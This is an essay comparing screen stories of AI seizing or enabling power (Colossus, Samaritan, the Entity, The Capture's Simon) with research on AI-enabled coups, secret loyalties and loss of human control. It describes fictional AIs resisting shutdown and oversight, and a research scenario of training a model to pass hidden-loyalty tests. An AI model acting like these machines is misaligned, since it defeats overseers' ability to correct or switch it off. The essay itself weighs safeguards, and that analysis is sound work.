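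With the chip, the plot meets every criterion for an AI power grab except that the army is not an AI. Palpatine sets the goal and gains from it, and only surgery can disable the chip. He is also the clones' lawful commander, so an observer might have taken Order 66 for a legitimate command. The clones' obedience counts as a secret loyalty because the Senate, the Jedi and the clones themselves do not know the chip's purpose, and the clones can't weigh the order once they hear it. Until the order comes, a clone with a chip behaves exactly like a loyal one, so the Jedi could not infer loyalty from years of good service.

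In the series, the chip in a trooper called Tup malfunctions early, and he kills a Jedi. His friend Fives investigates, discovers the chip and has his own removed. The Jedi have the evidence but rely on the cloners to explain it. The cloners, who are part of the conspiracy, say the chip only makes the soldiers less aggressive. Fives tries to warn his commanders but sounds deranged, and another clone shoots him dead.

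Living soldiers, even clones, vary in ways that copies of a program do not, and some disobey. In the *Star Wars* series *The Bad Batch* (2021–2024), genetic mutations let a squad of clones resist Order 66, the command to kill the Jedi. Later in the saga the stormtroopers are ordinary humans, and in *The Force Awakens* (2015) one of them, Finn, refuses to fire on villagers and deserts.

### Second keys and inspections

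The table compares the checks available in each story. A second key means a machine acts only if two people who do not answer to each other both agree.

| Story | Human refusal | Second key | Inspection | What ends the plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Winter Soldier* | Delays the launch | None; the official Fury asks for a delay is in the plot | Fury grows suspicious but is attacked | Heroes replace the control chips |
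| *Elysium* | None, as robots do the guarding | None | None | Max steals the program and Spider uses it |
| *RoboCop* (1987) | Police strike over staffing and money | None, but the chairman can fire an executive | Nobody outside OCP knows the fourth directive | The chairman fires Jones and RoboCop shoots him |
| *RoboCop* (2014) | Norton helps Murphy escape and testifies | The president can veto repeal of the ban | None before Norton speaks out | Murphy shoots Sellars and the president vetoes |
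| Order 66 | A few clones resist | None | Fives finds the chip, but the cloners explain it away | Nothing; Palpatine takes power |

None of the armed machines in these stories requires a second person to approve its use, perhaps because an effective check would end the plot too early. The value of such a check depends on who the approvers are. If one in ten of S.H.I.E.L.D.'s senior officials secretly belonged to Hydra, and two were picked at random to approve a launch, both would be conspirators about once in a hundred times. Pierce, however, would have had a say in choosing them, so those odds would not apply. A judge or a legislator from outside the agency would be a better choice, though a government that expected a sudden attack would object to waiting for one. The rule must also be kept where the builder cannot alter it alone, since Carlyle could have deleted it from Elysium's computer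 as easily as he changed who was president.

RoboCop would have been the easiest to inspect, because his directives are a short list with one line hidden. A city that refused to accept a policeman with a classified instruction would have found the problem before he went on patrol. Finding the control chips in the Star Wars clones would have required a surgeon who did not work for the cloners. A modern AI learns much of its behaviour from examples, so a secret loyalty might not exist as a separate line or part that an inspector could find. Researchers are now working on this problem.

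## Controllers who end up obeying the machine

In another group of stories, a government or conspirator starts out commanding an AI and ends up obeying it. It is hard to say who sets the AI's goals, who can switch it off and who gains, because the answers change partway through.

The cases differ in what would happen if a holder's order conflicted with the AI's plan. An AI that has broken free refuses the order and can get its way. An AI whose holders depend on it might obey, but nobody gives the order because they no longer trust their own judgement or can't do the work themselves. Holders who have submitted could give the order but believe they shouldn't. The machine is in charge in each case, but only breaking free fits the usual idea of a rogue AI takeover.

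### Weapons with no off switch

In Joseph Sargent's *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the American government puts its nuclear missiles under the control of Colossus, a computer designed by the scientist Charles Forbin. Colossus sits inside a mountain with its own power supply and a barrier of lethal radiation that keeps everyone out. The government regards this as the main advantage, because enemies can't sabotage the computer and a president can't start a war in a panic or lose his nerve when it is time to retaliate. In the film's source, a 1966 novel by D. F. Jones, the president is glad to be rid of the burden, while Forbin has doubts.

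Colossus soon detects a similar Soviet computer, Guardian, and asks for a connection to it. The two machines develop a language that no human can follow. When Washington and Moscow cut the line, each machine fires a missile at the other's country. The leaders restore the connection in time for Colossus to destroy the missile heading for Texas, but too late to save a Soviet town.

Every attempt to regain control has to take place under Colossus's cameras. When programmers try to overload it, it orders their execution. When technicians pretend to service the missiles while fitting dummy parts, it lets them continue for a while, then explodes warheads in their silos. Forbin does a little better by persuading it that he needs private nights with a lover, who is actually a colleague carrying messages for him.

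Colossus finally tells the world that its makers built it to prevent war and that it has done so. It has broken free in an unusual way, because it still has the goal the government gave it. The government can no longer amend that goal, for instance by adding that people should also remain free. Anyone who designs a weapon to resist interference has to decide whose interference to allow. A better off switch would have helped, but Forbin's employers treated all interference as a threat, including their own, and deliberately left it out for fear that the wrong person would use it.

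### Why governments would rather own the Entity

The Entity, the bodiless AI in *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning* (2023) and *The Final Reckoning* (2025), breaks free before the governments in the story understand it. American officials had used an early version as a cyberweapon against a Russian submarine, which the Entity sank. It now moves through the world's networks and can alter digital records, so intelligence staff type up paper copies. Its original source code lies in the submarine's wreck, and a key in two halves gives access to it.

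Ethan Hunt, an American agent, wants to destroy the Entity. Each government searching for the key would most like to have the Entity for itself and would least like a rival to have it. Destroying it is every government's second choice, so they could agree to that as a compromise, but whoever reached the source code first could break the agreement and keep the Entity.

The governments also need to believe that ownership is possible. Suppose that controlling the Entity is worth 1 to a government, that destroying it is worth 0, and that trying to control it and failing costs L. If p is the chance of success, trying is better than destroying it only when

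p − (1 − p) × L > 0, which means p > L / (1 + L)

If failure is nine times as bad as success is good, the government needs to be more than 90 per cent sure of success, and if failure is 99 times as bad, more than 99 per cent sure. Since failure here could mean nuclear war, the officials chasing the key must be either extremely confident or more afraid of a rival than of the machine.

The films side with Hunt. Gabriel, the Entity's human agent, kills Denlinger, the American intelligence chief who wants sole control of it. In the second film, the Entity has discarded Gabriel, who now wants to control it himself. It takes over one country's nuclear arsenal after another, and it has worshippers inside governments who have submitted to it. President Sloane's advisers want her to strike first, but she takes the American arsenal offline. Hunt's team traps the Entity in a small storage device, which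 he ends up holding, so the only safeguard is his own restraint, as with the hero of *The Dark Knight*.

### Simon's advice

Dependence is the most ordinary of the three routes, and the third series of *The Capture* (2026) is about people who have become dependent or claim that they have. It begins a year after Rachel Carey exposed Correction, the intelligence services' practice of faking footage. She is now acting commander of counter-terrorism and is introducing a camera system called Veritas. Pickard (2026) explains in *Caught on camera* that each camera stores its footage internally and also sends it to a network, and the police receive an alert if the two versions differ.

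A gunman then kills Isaac Turner, the favourite to become prime minister. He points his gun at Carey too, but doesn't fire. Doctored footage shows the killer as James Whitlock, whom Correction had once put in prison. The real gunman turns up as Carey's new superior, under the name Noah Pierson.

Pierson belongs to E Squadron, a special forces unit nicknamed the Increment, whose leaders keep consulting someone called Simon. In the fourth episode, according to TV Guide, they ask how to get their plans back on track, Simon suggests "executive action", and a trap is set for Carey. Viewers learn that Simon is an AI only in the fifth of six episodes.

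Fear reports in *The Capture series 3 ending explained* that the military uses Simon to support, map, execute and command operations. In that order, the verbs describe an adviser becoming a commander. An officer can reject Simon's advice. An officer who lets Simon draw up the whole plan can still cancel it, but would find it hard to change one part. By the last stage, soldiers receive orders that no officer has thought through. The argument for each step is that Simon can weigh more risks than officers on the ground, and so removes human error.

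Simon also changes the objective during an operation. Pierson sets out to rescue Carey from his own unit. When he powers up the device in his chest, he finds a new mission to shoot Gemma Garland, the former head of Correction, at a public inquiry. With her dead, the public will assume Correction is finished. He carries out the order and later tells Carey he was as surprised as anyone.

Vincenty writes in *The Capture Season 3 Ending Explained* that the military chiefs have given up their "power—and thinking" to Simon, but the plot gives reasons to doubt that they have given up much.

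- They profit from what it orders. Simon predicted that Turner would start a war with Russia, or would fail to start one. Pierson says it was "whatever was cool with The Complex at the time", meaning the military and the arms industry. The unit blames the murder on Russia, Britain prepares for war, and Colonel Figgis, who heads the unit, gets the higher military spending he wants.
- They still ask the questions. Near the end, Figgis tells Carey, "We asked Simon what it would take for Rachel Carey to use Correction." She has just done so, releasing altered footage that showed who really killed Turner, and has unwittingly helped the unit's plan.
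- The one man who objected was a subordinate. Pierson refused to kill Turner and tried to leave. His superiors forced him through the device in his chest, without which he can barely function. Nobody reaches for Simon's off switch, but the soldier has one inside him.

Viewers could tell whether Figgis obeys Simon or merely agrees with it only if Simon ordered him to do something that would badly harm him, such as resigning or confessing to the murder. In the series, Simon's orders ruin Turner, Garland, Whitlock, Pierson and Carey, while Figgis and his friends drink a toast. It is also odd that a system worried about war with Russia frames Russia for an assassination. Figgis answers that a country that wants peace must prepare for war, which he would probably say even without a computer.

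Pierson calls the leaders an "AI worshipping cult", which would make this a case of submission. theartsdesk's *The Capture, Series 3, BBC One review* describes the unit as the arm of "a secret cabal of deep-state insiders" and does not mention Simon. The review appeared before the last episode, so its author may have been avoiding spoilers, but the description would also fit a story without AI. Insights' *The Capture’s Most Terrifying Prediction Has Already Come True* argues that the villains are the people who rely on the AI, which only amplifies what they intend, but it also says that Simon destroys human agency. These claims are hard to reconcile, because a system that amplified the leaders' intentions would leave them in charge.

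The series' makers encouraged the view that the leaders are responsible. Before the broadcast, the producer Derek Ritchie told Pickard that the series was about how technology and the state work together and what that means for liberty. Its creator, Ben Chanan, told the *Guardian*, in an interview that Insights quotes, that E Squadron operates outside the regular special forces and answers only to itself and MI6. Military consultants advised him, and one of the production's police advisers knew a former member. That supports the portrayal of an unaccountable unit, but not the idea that its officers would let a computer choose their targets.

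### What the government thinks it has bought

In *Person of Interest*, John Greer, who runs Decima, submits to Samaritan, the rival to the Machine. Samaritan also gains power over the American government, which comes to depend on the system while believing that it has hired a contractor.

When Senator Garrison gives Decima the surveillance feeds at the end of the third season, Samaritan asks for instructions. Greer, until then a familiar kind of conspirator, could name any goal he likes. Instead he asks, "What, my dear Samaritan, are your commands for us?" He becomes the first subject of a ruler he put in place himself, and he makes that choice for everyone else too. This sets the story apart from those in which a rogue AI turns against the people who control it, or in which they rule through it.

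In the fourth season, officials treat Samaritan as a better version of the old programme. Samaritan identifies terrorists, and Control, the head of the programme, sends agents to kill them. Garrison assumes that he can end the arrangement whenever he likes.

Control gradually learns otherwise. After her agents kill a group of suspects in Detroit, Samaritan refuses to let her see a hard drive belonging to Yasin Said, who escaped. Garrison orders Greer to open it, and Greer threatens to cut off the service. The threat works because the government now has no other source of warnings. When her agents find Said's laptop, it overheats and bursts into flames, and they receive orders for another mission. Control catches Said herself near Toronto. He says he and his friends were programmers working for an employer they never met. If so, Samaritan has been using the government's assassins to kill its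 own staff.

Control shoots him anyway. Later she visits the New York Stock Exchange, where Finch's team claims to have fought Samaritan's agents, and finds signs of a cleanup. By the end of the season she has discovered a memo forged in her name and what looks like preparation for a bombing. Garrison will not believe that Decima would plan an attack and refuses to shut Samaritan down.

Control holds Greer at gunpoint and sends men to protect the Supreme Court, which is about to hear a case on surveillance, from a suspected bomb attack. Greer explains that there is no bomb. Samaritan planted the clues to see who would act against it, and Control has failed the test. Greer's men take her away and kill the agent who helped her. Garrison, who did nothing, keeps his position. Such tests expose any official who tries to take power back, and after a few of them only officials who would never try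 will be left.

Samaritan contacts the White House too, through a boy named Gabriel, who warns the chief of staff of a financial crash and demands to see the president. In the fifth season it causes a flu outbreak so that people will need vaccinations, which will give it their DNA and help it decide who should live. Greer, its holder, suffocates himself in a sealed room in an attempt to kill Finch, who has come to destroy Samaritan. He would not regard his own death as a defeat. By this point, switching Samaritan off is itself a disaster, because the computer virus Finch releases cripples networks around the world and damages his own Machine. Samaritan escapes to a satellite, and Reese dies stopping that last copy.

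### Rulers who cannot be told from their machines

In Jean-Luc Godard's *Alphaville* (1965), the computer Alpha 60 governs a city where people who show emotion face execution and officials keep removing words from the dictionary. The film never shows control passing from a person to the machine. The computer's creator, Professor von Braun, lives in the city and serves the same ideal of pure logic. Lemmy Caution, a secret agent from outside, has orders to deal with both.

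Viewers of *Alphaville* cannot tell whether von Braun commands Alpha 60 or obeys it, because the two never disagree and want the same society and a war against the same neighbours. Caution has to defeat them separately. He shoots von Braun and gives Alpha 60 a riddle that it breaks down trying to solve. The citizens stagger about when the computer fails, so they at least had become dependent on it. In *Westworld*, Serac repeats lines from an earpiece, which makes it similarly unclear who is speaking, although viewers eventually hear the voice.

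The third season of *Silo* (2026) reverses the usual twist, in which a machine turns out to be in control. People living in sealed underground shelters face an algorithm that may kill them all. Opie (2026), in *Silo season 3 ending explained*, reports that "that algorithm is actually a person", who cares little whether they live. In the finale, according to The National (2026), a man called Troy offers the heroine, Juliette, a promise not to use the "Safeguard" if her silo makes no attempt to contact another. She pretends to accept while planning to attack the command centre.

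A human ruler has good reason to hide behind an algorithm, because people may think they can bargain with a man or shame him, but a calculation seems to leave nothing to discuss. Figgis may use Simon in much the same way, though Simon is a real machine.

The table sets out the answers that each story gives by its later stages.

| AI | Who sets its goals | Who could switch it off | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
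| Colossus | The government did, and nobody can change them | Nobody | Nobody, except through an enforced peace |
| The Entity | The Entity | Hunt, if he finds the source code | Nobody; its human agents lose its favour or die |
| Simon | Doubtful; its orders suit Figgis's group | Probably Figgis's group, which never tries | Figgis's group and the arms industry |
| Samaritan | Samaritan, at Greer's invitation | Garrison at first, later only Finch | Greer's cause, though not Greer |
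| Alpha 60 | Alpha 60 and von Braun, without disagreement | Caution, by means of a riddle | The city's rulers |

### Why plots move towards the machine

The cynical explanation is dramatic convenience. A series that has already used a corrupt CIA officer and a technology company needs a bigger villain for its third season. A machine makes a good final enemy because it can be everywhere and nobody can arrest it. It also spares the writer from making likeable characters choose to murder. A villain that foresees everything can also explain away weak points in the plot. The Arts Desk complains that only Carey saw the killer's face when he shot Turner in front of a room full of journalists. Pierson's failure to shoot Carey could have looked like another weak point, but he explains that Simon predicted it.

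The more a plot relies on such foresight, the less believable it becomes. Suppose a plan needs ten things to happen, such as Pierson sparing Carey and Carey later faking footage, and Simon rates each as 90 per cent likely. If the ten are independent, the chance that they all happen is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. A sensible planner would prepare alternatives for steps that might fail, and a television audience would have to follow those too.

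The other explanation is that power handed to a capable system really is hard to take back, partly because people lose skills they stop practising. In an invented example, officers make the right decision 80 times in 100 and a system makes it 90 times, so following the system prevents ten mistakes per hundred decisions. After relying on it for some years, the officers are out of practice and right only 60 times. Taking over again would now cause thirty extra mistakes per hundred, so the system looks three times as valuable even though it is no better than it was.

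Secrecy and rivalry add to the difficulty. Control cannot take her suspicions to a court without revealing the programme, and governments fear that if they give up the Entity, another will use it. These pressures would exist even if the AI had no goals of its own. In *Atlas*, the rogue AI has one body that the heroine can fight. Murphy, writing about the film, suggests that people's everyday entanglement with AI may be a greater threat than a single rogue AI because it is much harder to capture or destroy.

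Small real-world failures give this explanation some support. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* mentions a company whose employment system wrongly marked a worker as surplus and then could not be stopped from dismissing him, and a digital exchange that lost $137 million when the only person who knew the master password died. These systems were far less capable than Colossus. The dismissal resembles dependence, since managers had no easy way to interrupt the procedure. The lost password is closer to the sealed mountain, where protection against intruders also keeps out the owners. Neither case shows that a system would resist its owners, though according to the paper, a superintelligence, an AI far cleverer than any human, might strongly resist being retired.

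Imagining each story without its machine helps to compare the two explanations. A secret committee could replace Simon with little damage to the plot, apart from the implausible predictions. *Colossus* is about a government's decision to remove people from the firing chain, so it would have no story. Samaritan falls in between, because a human conspirator could have deceived Garrison, but only a system that watched everybody could have tested the loyalty of everyone around him. Convenience therefore explains a good deal of *The Capture* and of the Entity's ability to be everywhere, but much less of *Colossus*.

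Most of these stories also pass quickly over how taking power back first became difficult. Forbin's government could have kept a door in the mountain. Garrison could have kept the Machine running as a second source of warnings, and E Squadron could have made officers plan some operations without Simon so that they kept the ability. These precautions are easy to take early on but hard to justify while the system works well.

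### Where the blame goes

When a machine takes control in the last act, the blame tends to shift to it as well. Just before shooting Whitlock, one of the unit's men tells him, "Simon says thank you." The cruel joke credits the killing to a computer, though the man fired the gun. Pierson says he is a soldier and follows orders. He has the better excuse, since his superiors could kill him through his implant, but he still shot two people.

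*Classification Schemas* classifies the human part in an AI failure as accidental, negligent, intentional or malicious. A negligent failure is one that people could have foreseen but did not, and an intentional one is deliberate but without malice, perhaps in the hope of a better result. None of the disasters here was accidental under this scheme. The president in *Colossus* was negligent, and had less excuse than most because the designer had doubts. Greer acted intentionally, sincerely believing that Samaritan would govern better than people do. Figgis's group acted maliciously towards Turner and Whitlock, however much advice it took.

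The scale is useful because it applies to the decision to put the machine in charge, or to keep it there when somebody could still have objected, regardless of who gives the orders at the end. Control's killing of Said is a harder case. Samaritan first identified him as a terrorist but then told her to drop the matter. She disobeyed, heard his explanation and shot him, so she cannot say the machine made her do it.

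*Person of Interest* treats Finch more gently. The Machine shows him a simulation of a world in which he never built it, where Samaritan arises anyway and nothing restrains it. This may comfort Finch, who has helped bring about many deaths, but he has no way to check a forecast made by his own creation.

In *The Capture*, switching Simon off would not solve Carey's problem. Figgis would still command his unit, and the judge who ran the inquiry would still be lying about who shot Garland. According to Telly Visions' *‘The Capture’ Season 3 is Possessed by AI*, Carey ends by asking a would-be whistleblower whether the evidence will be enough against everything the other side can produce.

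## How the plots compare with research on real seizures of power

Carey's doubt about whether evidence will be enough also matters to researchers who study how people could use AI to take over a real country. In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research centre in Oxford, published a report on how AI could remove the need for a great many people to go along with a coup. It covers AI that is loyal to one leader, AI with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful AI capabilities.

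### How a small group could do without everyone else

An AI's loyalty to one leader need not be secret. In a scenario Hadshar described to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, a head of state puts AI into the ministries and the armed forces and has its developers train it to follow him instead of the constitution. AI also replaces many of the officials and court staff who might have objected. If he later cancels an election, much of the government will carry out the order.

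The head of an AI company could gain similar power without the government's knowledge. He could order the company's AI to build a hidden loyalty to him into its successor, which would build the same loyalty into the next model. If the company is far ahead of its rivals, it may become one of the few suppliers of government systems, and parts of the army and civil service would run on software secretly loyal to someone outside the government. Hadshar noted that the company head might never need to seize the radio stations, because he could tell the systems to ignore certain orders.

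In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an interview for a podcast about AI risk, Davidson considered who inside a company could build a secret loyalty into an AI model. The staff who shape a model's personality and goals late in training are best placed to do it, and another team would normally test the model for bad behaviour. Plotters would ideally have people on both teams. But if the first team can read the second team's tests, it can train the model to pass them, so Davidson wants companies to keep the two teams apart. He also agreed with his host that plotters would have to get their AI into the army before competitors did, since a coup would be much harder if another company's AI ran half the military.

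Exclusive access is the simplest of the three. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on companies' internal use of AI, describes a hypothetical executive and a few trusted researchers who have unrestricted access to their company's next system. Without oversight, some of them could use it to gain power for themselves. Hadshar compares such a system to a workforce of millions that never sleeps and that its owner can enlarge by paying for more computers.

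*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) suggests that a totalitarian regime could arise without a plot. Governments afraid of AI-made bioweapons and disinformation might turn to intense surveillance and restrict powerful AI to a trusted minority. The result could be a regime that no longer needed millions of willing officials. Totalitarian regimes have often been vulnerable when a dictator died, but AI could keep one running after his death. The paper explains why power might be hard to win back, but covers how anyone would take it in much less detail than the 2025 report.

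Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 per cent, a number he called "very made up". He thought some conditions were likely, such as a very small number of companies building the most powerful AI, but he doubted that an executive would do something truly egregious and that the scheme would work technically. If each of those steps has a 40 per cent chance, the chance of both is 16 per cent. He added that the chances of a coup by a company and by a head of state might need to be added together, which would raise the total. The figure illustrates which steps he doubts and is not a measurement.

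Hadshar has since widened the account. In the December 2025 interview, she said that extreme wealth and a public too confused to see what was happening would matter alongside deliberate power grabs. In the America she imagines, elections continue, but parties choose candidates with the help of biased AI from technology companies. The candidates compete to promise the largest handouts to people without jobs, while a few oligarchs settle foreign policy and investment, all without a coup on any single day. She expects this only if AI becomes able to do most human work, and said she would worry much less if AI stayed at its late 2025 level.

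*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that, in all these accounts, concentrated power does not by itself show that the public would permanently lose control. Anyone who predicts a permanent loss also has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

### Twelve stories side by side

| Story | Holder | How the holder got the AI | What the AI does | What stops it |
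|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Person of Interest* | Greer's firm, Decima | Stole the software; a senator supplied the data | Finds and tests opponents | A virus and the loss of the last copy |
| *The Circle* | The company's founders | Built it; customers supply the pictures | Finds anyone | Mae publishes the founders' secrets, but the cameras stay |
| *The Dark Knight* | Batman | Built it in secret | Maps a city through its phones | Fox destroys it |
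| *Psycho-Pass* | The brains inside Sibyl | Society adopted the system | Scores people and authorises shootings | Nothing |
| *Westworld*, season 3 | Serac | Built it with a partner | Forecasts and steers lives | Caleb orders it to erase itself |
| *The Capture*, series 1–2 | British and American intelligence officials | Ran it within their services | Fakes footage | Carey exposes it |
| *Mountainhead* | Ven, who owns a social network | Owns the company | Lets users make fakes | Nothing |
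| *The Running Man* (2025) | The Network | Owns it | Fakes news | A true recording starts a revolt |
| *The Winter Soldier* | Hydra | Infiltrated the agency that commissioned it | Picks targets and kills them | Heroes replace the control chips |
| *Elysium* | Delacourt, the defence secretary | Bribed the contractor | Makes her president, with robot guards | Max steals the program |
| *RoboCop* (2014) | OmniCorp | Makes it | Polices the city but spares executives | Murphy kills Sellars; the president vetoes |
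| *The Capture*, series 3 | Figgis's military unit | Adopted it as a planning tool | Plans killings and cover-ups | Nothing |

In nine of the twelve plots, the holder built, owned or already ran the system. The exceptions, Decima, Hydra and Delacourt, each relied on someone with legitimate access. This fits the research quite well. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also lists a country's foreign enemies among those who might seize an automated army, and points out that a cyber-attack on such an army can give the attacker control of its weapons as well as disable them. None of the twelve holders is a foreign government.

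The fourth column differs more from the research. Most of these AIs watch, forecast, forge or shoot. Hadshar worries mainly about an AI that does office work, such as analysis, negotiation, planning and the many small jobs that keep an organisation running. Only Simon in *The Capture*, who is a planner, comes close, and viewers learn about his work mainly through his orders. A drone is easier to show on film than a ministry that no longer needs its staff's cooperation.

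In the last column, somebody destroys or reprograms five of the systems. Three more stories end with exposure, although the cameras keep running in *The Circle*. Nothing stops the AI in another three. In *RoboCop*, a president uses his legal powers, but only after a cyborg has shot the chief executive. No court, election or inspection ends any of the plots by itself.

### Hidden plots and open ones

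Nearly all the people and groups who hold power in these stories depend on the public not knowing something, whereas real seizures of power can be open and at least partly legal. According to *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on the balance of power between states, companies, people and AI, states have historically used crises to expand their authority through emergency measures that bypass normal democratic checks. Greer has to fake an emergency in *Person of Interest*, but a government can use a real one when it occurs.

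A system introduced openly can also change its purpose. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) traced six real AI systems in six countries from conception to current use. One of them, Sfera, began as a way to pay for the Moscow metro by face recognition. No one had to hide the cameras, because passengers had been told they were a convenience. The paper cites reports that by 2022 the authorities had detained 141 people identified through Sfera for taking part in protests. A 2022 Russian law restricts how organisations handle biometric data but exempts intelligence and law enforcement.

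Secrecy is still a fair choice for a thriller because it gives the hero something to find, whereas audiences would struggle to enjoy watching a parliament renew an emergency law for six years. Secret loyalties also depend on concealment, so on this point stories like *Elysium* and *Revenge of the Sith* are closer to the research than a drama about legislation would be.

*The Digital Gorilla* proposes less dramatic remedies for an open seizure of power: laws that make emergency systems switch off automatically after a set time, independent boards that can withdraw permission, and compulsory public reports. An expiry date on Senator Garrison's permission would have forced Greer to ask for it again in public, though it would not have stopped Samaritan from cheating.

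### One machine or hundreds

Samaritan, Rehoboam, Sibyl and Elysium's central computer each run nearly everything. Davidson instead expects "hundreds of different AI systems controlling hundreds of different bits of equipment", including robots and drones, with each system designed for its own job. A general AI with a secret loyalty would therefore have to help design the weapons and their software so that they all ended up obeying the plotters. Military contractors would be reviewing the designs, and the armed forces would already be looking for Chinese sabotage. Davidson thinks this may be too difficult, and counts that as a reason for hope.

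Invented numbers show why the number of systems matters. Suppose that a hidden flaw has a 95 per cent chance of getting past the reviewers of any one system. The chance that it gets past all the reviewers of 100 systems is

0.95^100 ≈ 0.006

or about 1 in 170. If the plotters need only the 20 systems that guard the capital, the chance rises to 36 per cent. Both figures assume that reviewers catch flaws independently. If the same AI also does the reviewing, it may miss every flaw or none, and the advantage of having many systems largely disappears.

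The single machine in these stories is best defended as a stand-in for a single supplier. Hadshar thinks a company with a large lead would probably become one of the government's only providers. The important fact in *RoboCop* is that OmniCorp makes all the robots.

Many separate systems can also be dangerous. Sania and colleagues compared centralised systems with the licence-plate cameras that the American company Flock Safety has placed in more than 6,000 cities. Businesses, homeowners' associations and private citizens own the data their cameras collect. Some owners share it informally with the police, which has given federal agencies a way round state laws. Officers must record a reason for each search, but many write something vague, and the company cannot detect abuse by its users. A film hero could not destroy this network by breaking into one building, and it isn't clear whom a court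 should order to switch it off.

*The Circle*, whose cameras belong to millions of customers, understands this better than most of the other stories.

### Plotters and people who drift

Screen villains usually plan their takeovers. Greer spends years arranging his emergency, and Hydra has worked inside S.H.I.E.L.D. since the Second World War. In real systems, harm often comes from people trying to meet a target or save time. Sania and colleagues describe Lavender, a system that the Israeli military has used in Gaza to suggest people to attack. The military says analysts check each target against international law and its own rules. According to investigative reports, analysts spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked only that the person was male, to meet performance standards. If so, the human check failed because of pressure to meet those standards, without anyone plotting to remove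 it.

Davidson expects company leaders to drift too, using AI to gain a little more influence at a time. He cites Elon Musk's changes to the instructions of his chatbot Grok, which were meant to make it promote political views Musk liked. Davidson is much less sure that any of these leaders would go further and build a secret loyalty. In the earlier accounts, Hibbard's baffled chief executive, who tells his AI to maximise profits, also drifts.

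Researchers disagree about whether drift is the greater danger. In her write-up of her 80,000 Hours interview with Hadshar, Qureshi says she worries more about bad actors than about structural forces, because an adversary will keep trying. Hadshar agreed after some hesitation, saying that the world would probably contain such people. The 2025 report on coups is also about people who intend to take power. A film in which a schemer controls the AI therefore follows one of the researchers' own scenarios. It also gives the audience a person to watch rather than a performance target.

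Stories about gradual drift and stories about deliberate plots fit together if the drift comes first. Officials collect data for ordinary reasons, contractors automate checks to save money, and the system is ready when somebody with a plan takes office. The takeover in *Person of Interest* depends on both Garrison's drift and Greer's plot. *The Capture* also combines the two, since its later conspirators inherit a method that Garland had defended as a way to convict the guilty.

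### After the truth comes out

On screen, publishing evidence often works very quickly. In *The Running Man*, a single recording starts a revolution. The six real systems covered in *From Democracies to Autocracies* give less reason for optimism. Only SlimmeCheck, which Amsterdam built to detect welfare fraud, has formally closed. Lavender may no longer be in use, partly because of international pressure, but this is unconfirmed. The other four were still expanding, even though journalists and human rights groups had described what the systems did.

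Six systems are a small sample, and the researchers chose ones with enough public documentation in English, so the results don't show how often exposure works. They also looked only for features that help authoritarian practice and left the features that restrain it for later work. But because all six systems had already received publicity, it is more telling that most survived. Amsterdam's system ended after a pilot study, which is not how any film in the table ends. Audits found that the system was more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants, and officials then dropped it.

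Hadshar also argues that a regime that controlled advanced AI might last. Rival powers conquered Nazi Germany and outcompeted the Soviet Union, but a government that dominated the whole world would have no rivals. Several powerful governments might instead use AI to enforce a permanent deal dividing the world between them, though she is not sure this will be technically possible.

These are reasons to expect that correction would be harder, but they do not prove that it would fail. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* is a useful check on pessimists as well as screenwriters, because anyone who says that a regime would last forever has to explain what happened to its courts, rivals, unions and disloyal officials. *Westworld* avoids this question by having Caleb erase the computer. Predictions of permanent tyranny also leave it unanswered if they say only that the computer is very powerful.

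Films have good reason to end tidily, because they last only about two hours. A countdown to a launch gives the story a deadline, and destroying the machine shows the audience that the danger has passed. A series has more time, and *The Capture* uses it to show exposure leading to a new abuse a year later.

### Which simplification misleads most

Secrecy is probably the worst of the four, because the tidy ending depends on it. Publishing a secret should end power that comes from keeping it, but people may learn nothing new when the power comes from a contract, a law and a lot of equipment that everybody knows about. A viewer who has learned to look for a hidden conspiracy could watch a government train its civil service AI to obey the president and see only an announcement about efficiency.

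The belief in one master machine is less harmful than the belief in secrecy. Someone who holds it might worry about the wrong computer but would still ask who controls it. The belief in deliberate villains can mislead people about officials who drift, but Hadshar and Davidson also fear deliberate villains. The belief in secrecy affects whether people notice a seizure of power at all. It is right in one important case, since nobody outside a company would notice a secret loyalty in its models without audits.

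A few stories avoid the problem. In *Psycho-Pass* people openly accept Sibyl's rule, and only the brains inside it are secret. In the 2014 *RoboCop*, OmniCorp relies mostly on lobbying, television and a popular product to overcome a law that stands in its way. *Mountainhead* comes closest to avoiding all four. Its harmful tools are on public sale, no single machine runs the world, the men drift into their plot and soon lose interest, and the product is still running at the end. It is a comedy, though, and it leaves out the governments that most concern researchers.

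### Whose government is the villain

A company or its owner has the AI in six of the twelve stories, officials or state bodies have it in five, and a vigilante has it in one. No president or prime minister has it. In *Elysium* the president is the target, and in *RoboCop* he casts the veto. The closest is Chancellor Palpatine in *Revenge of the Sith*, who heads a galactic government.

This is a serious omission, because heads of state are central to the research. Davidson thinks the risk is very large in countries that are already fairly autocratic, such as China and Russia, because their rulers have completed half or more of the steps before AI arrives. The word "coup" hardly fits these cases, because AI would mainly entrench an existing system. In *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar counts almost six billion people in countries without free and fair elections.

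Writers probably find companies and spy agencies convenient as villains. A film about a wicked president can look like an attack on the current one and offend voters, a risk that a made-up company avoids. Audiences know that spy agencies keep secrets, so they will readily believe in a secret plot. The choice is also partly accurate, since companies build the most powerful AI and Davidson sees few effective checks on their chief executives.

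Stories with different villains favour different remedies, and the remedies can conflict. Government oversight of companies looks like the answer in *RoboCop* but part of the problem in *The Capture*. In Qureshi's write-up, Hadshar gives the example of audits that search models for hidden loyalties. These would make it harder for a company to stage a coup, but they would also stop a well-meaning company from hiding a switch that disabled its systems if a government tried to use them to seize power.

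British and American producers can portray their own state as the wrongdoer, as the BBC does in *The Capture*, a series about abuses by British officials. But some stories soften the criticism. *The Winter Soldier* blames an old wartime enemy inside an American agency, and in the first two series of *The Capture* an American is responsible for much of the worst conduct. Foreign governments are mainly decoys in *The Capture*. The trail to China in the second series is false, and in the third the conspirators frame Russia.

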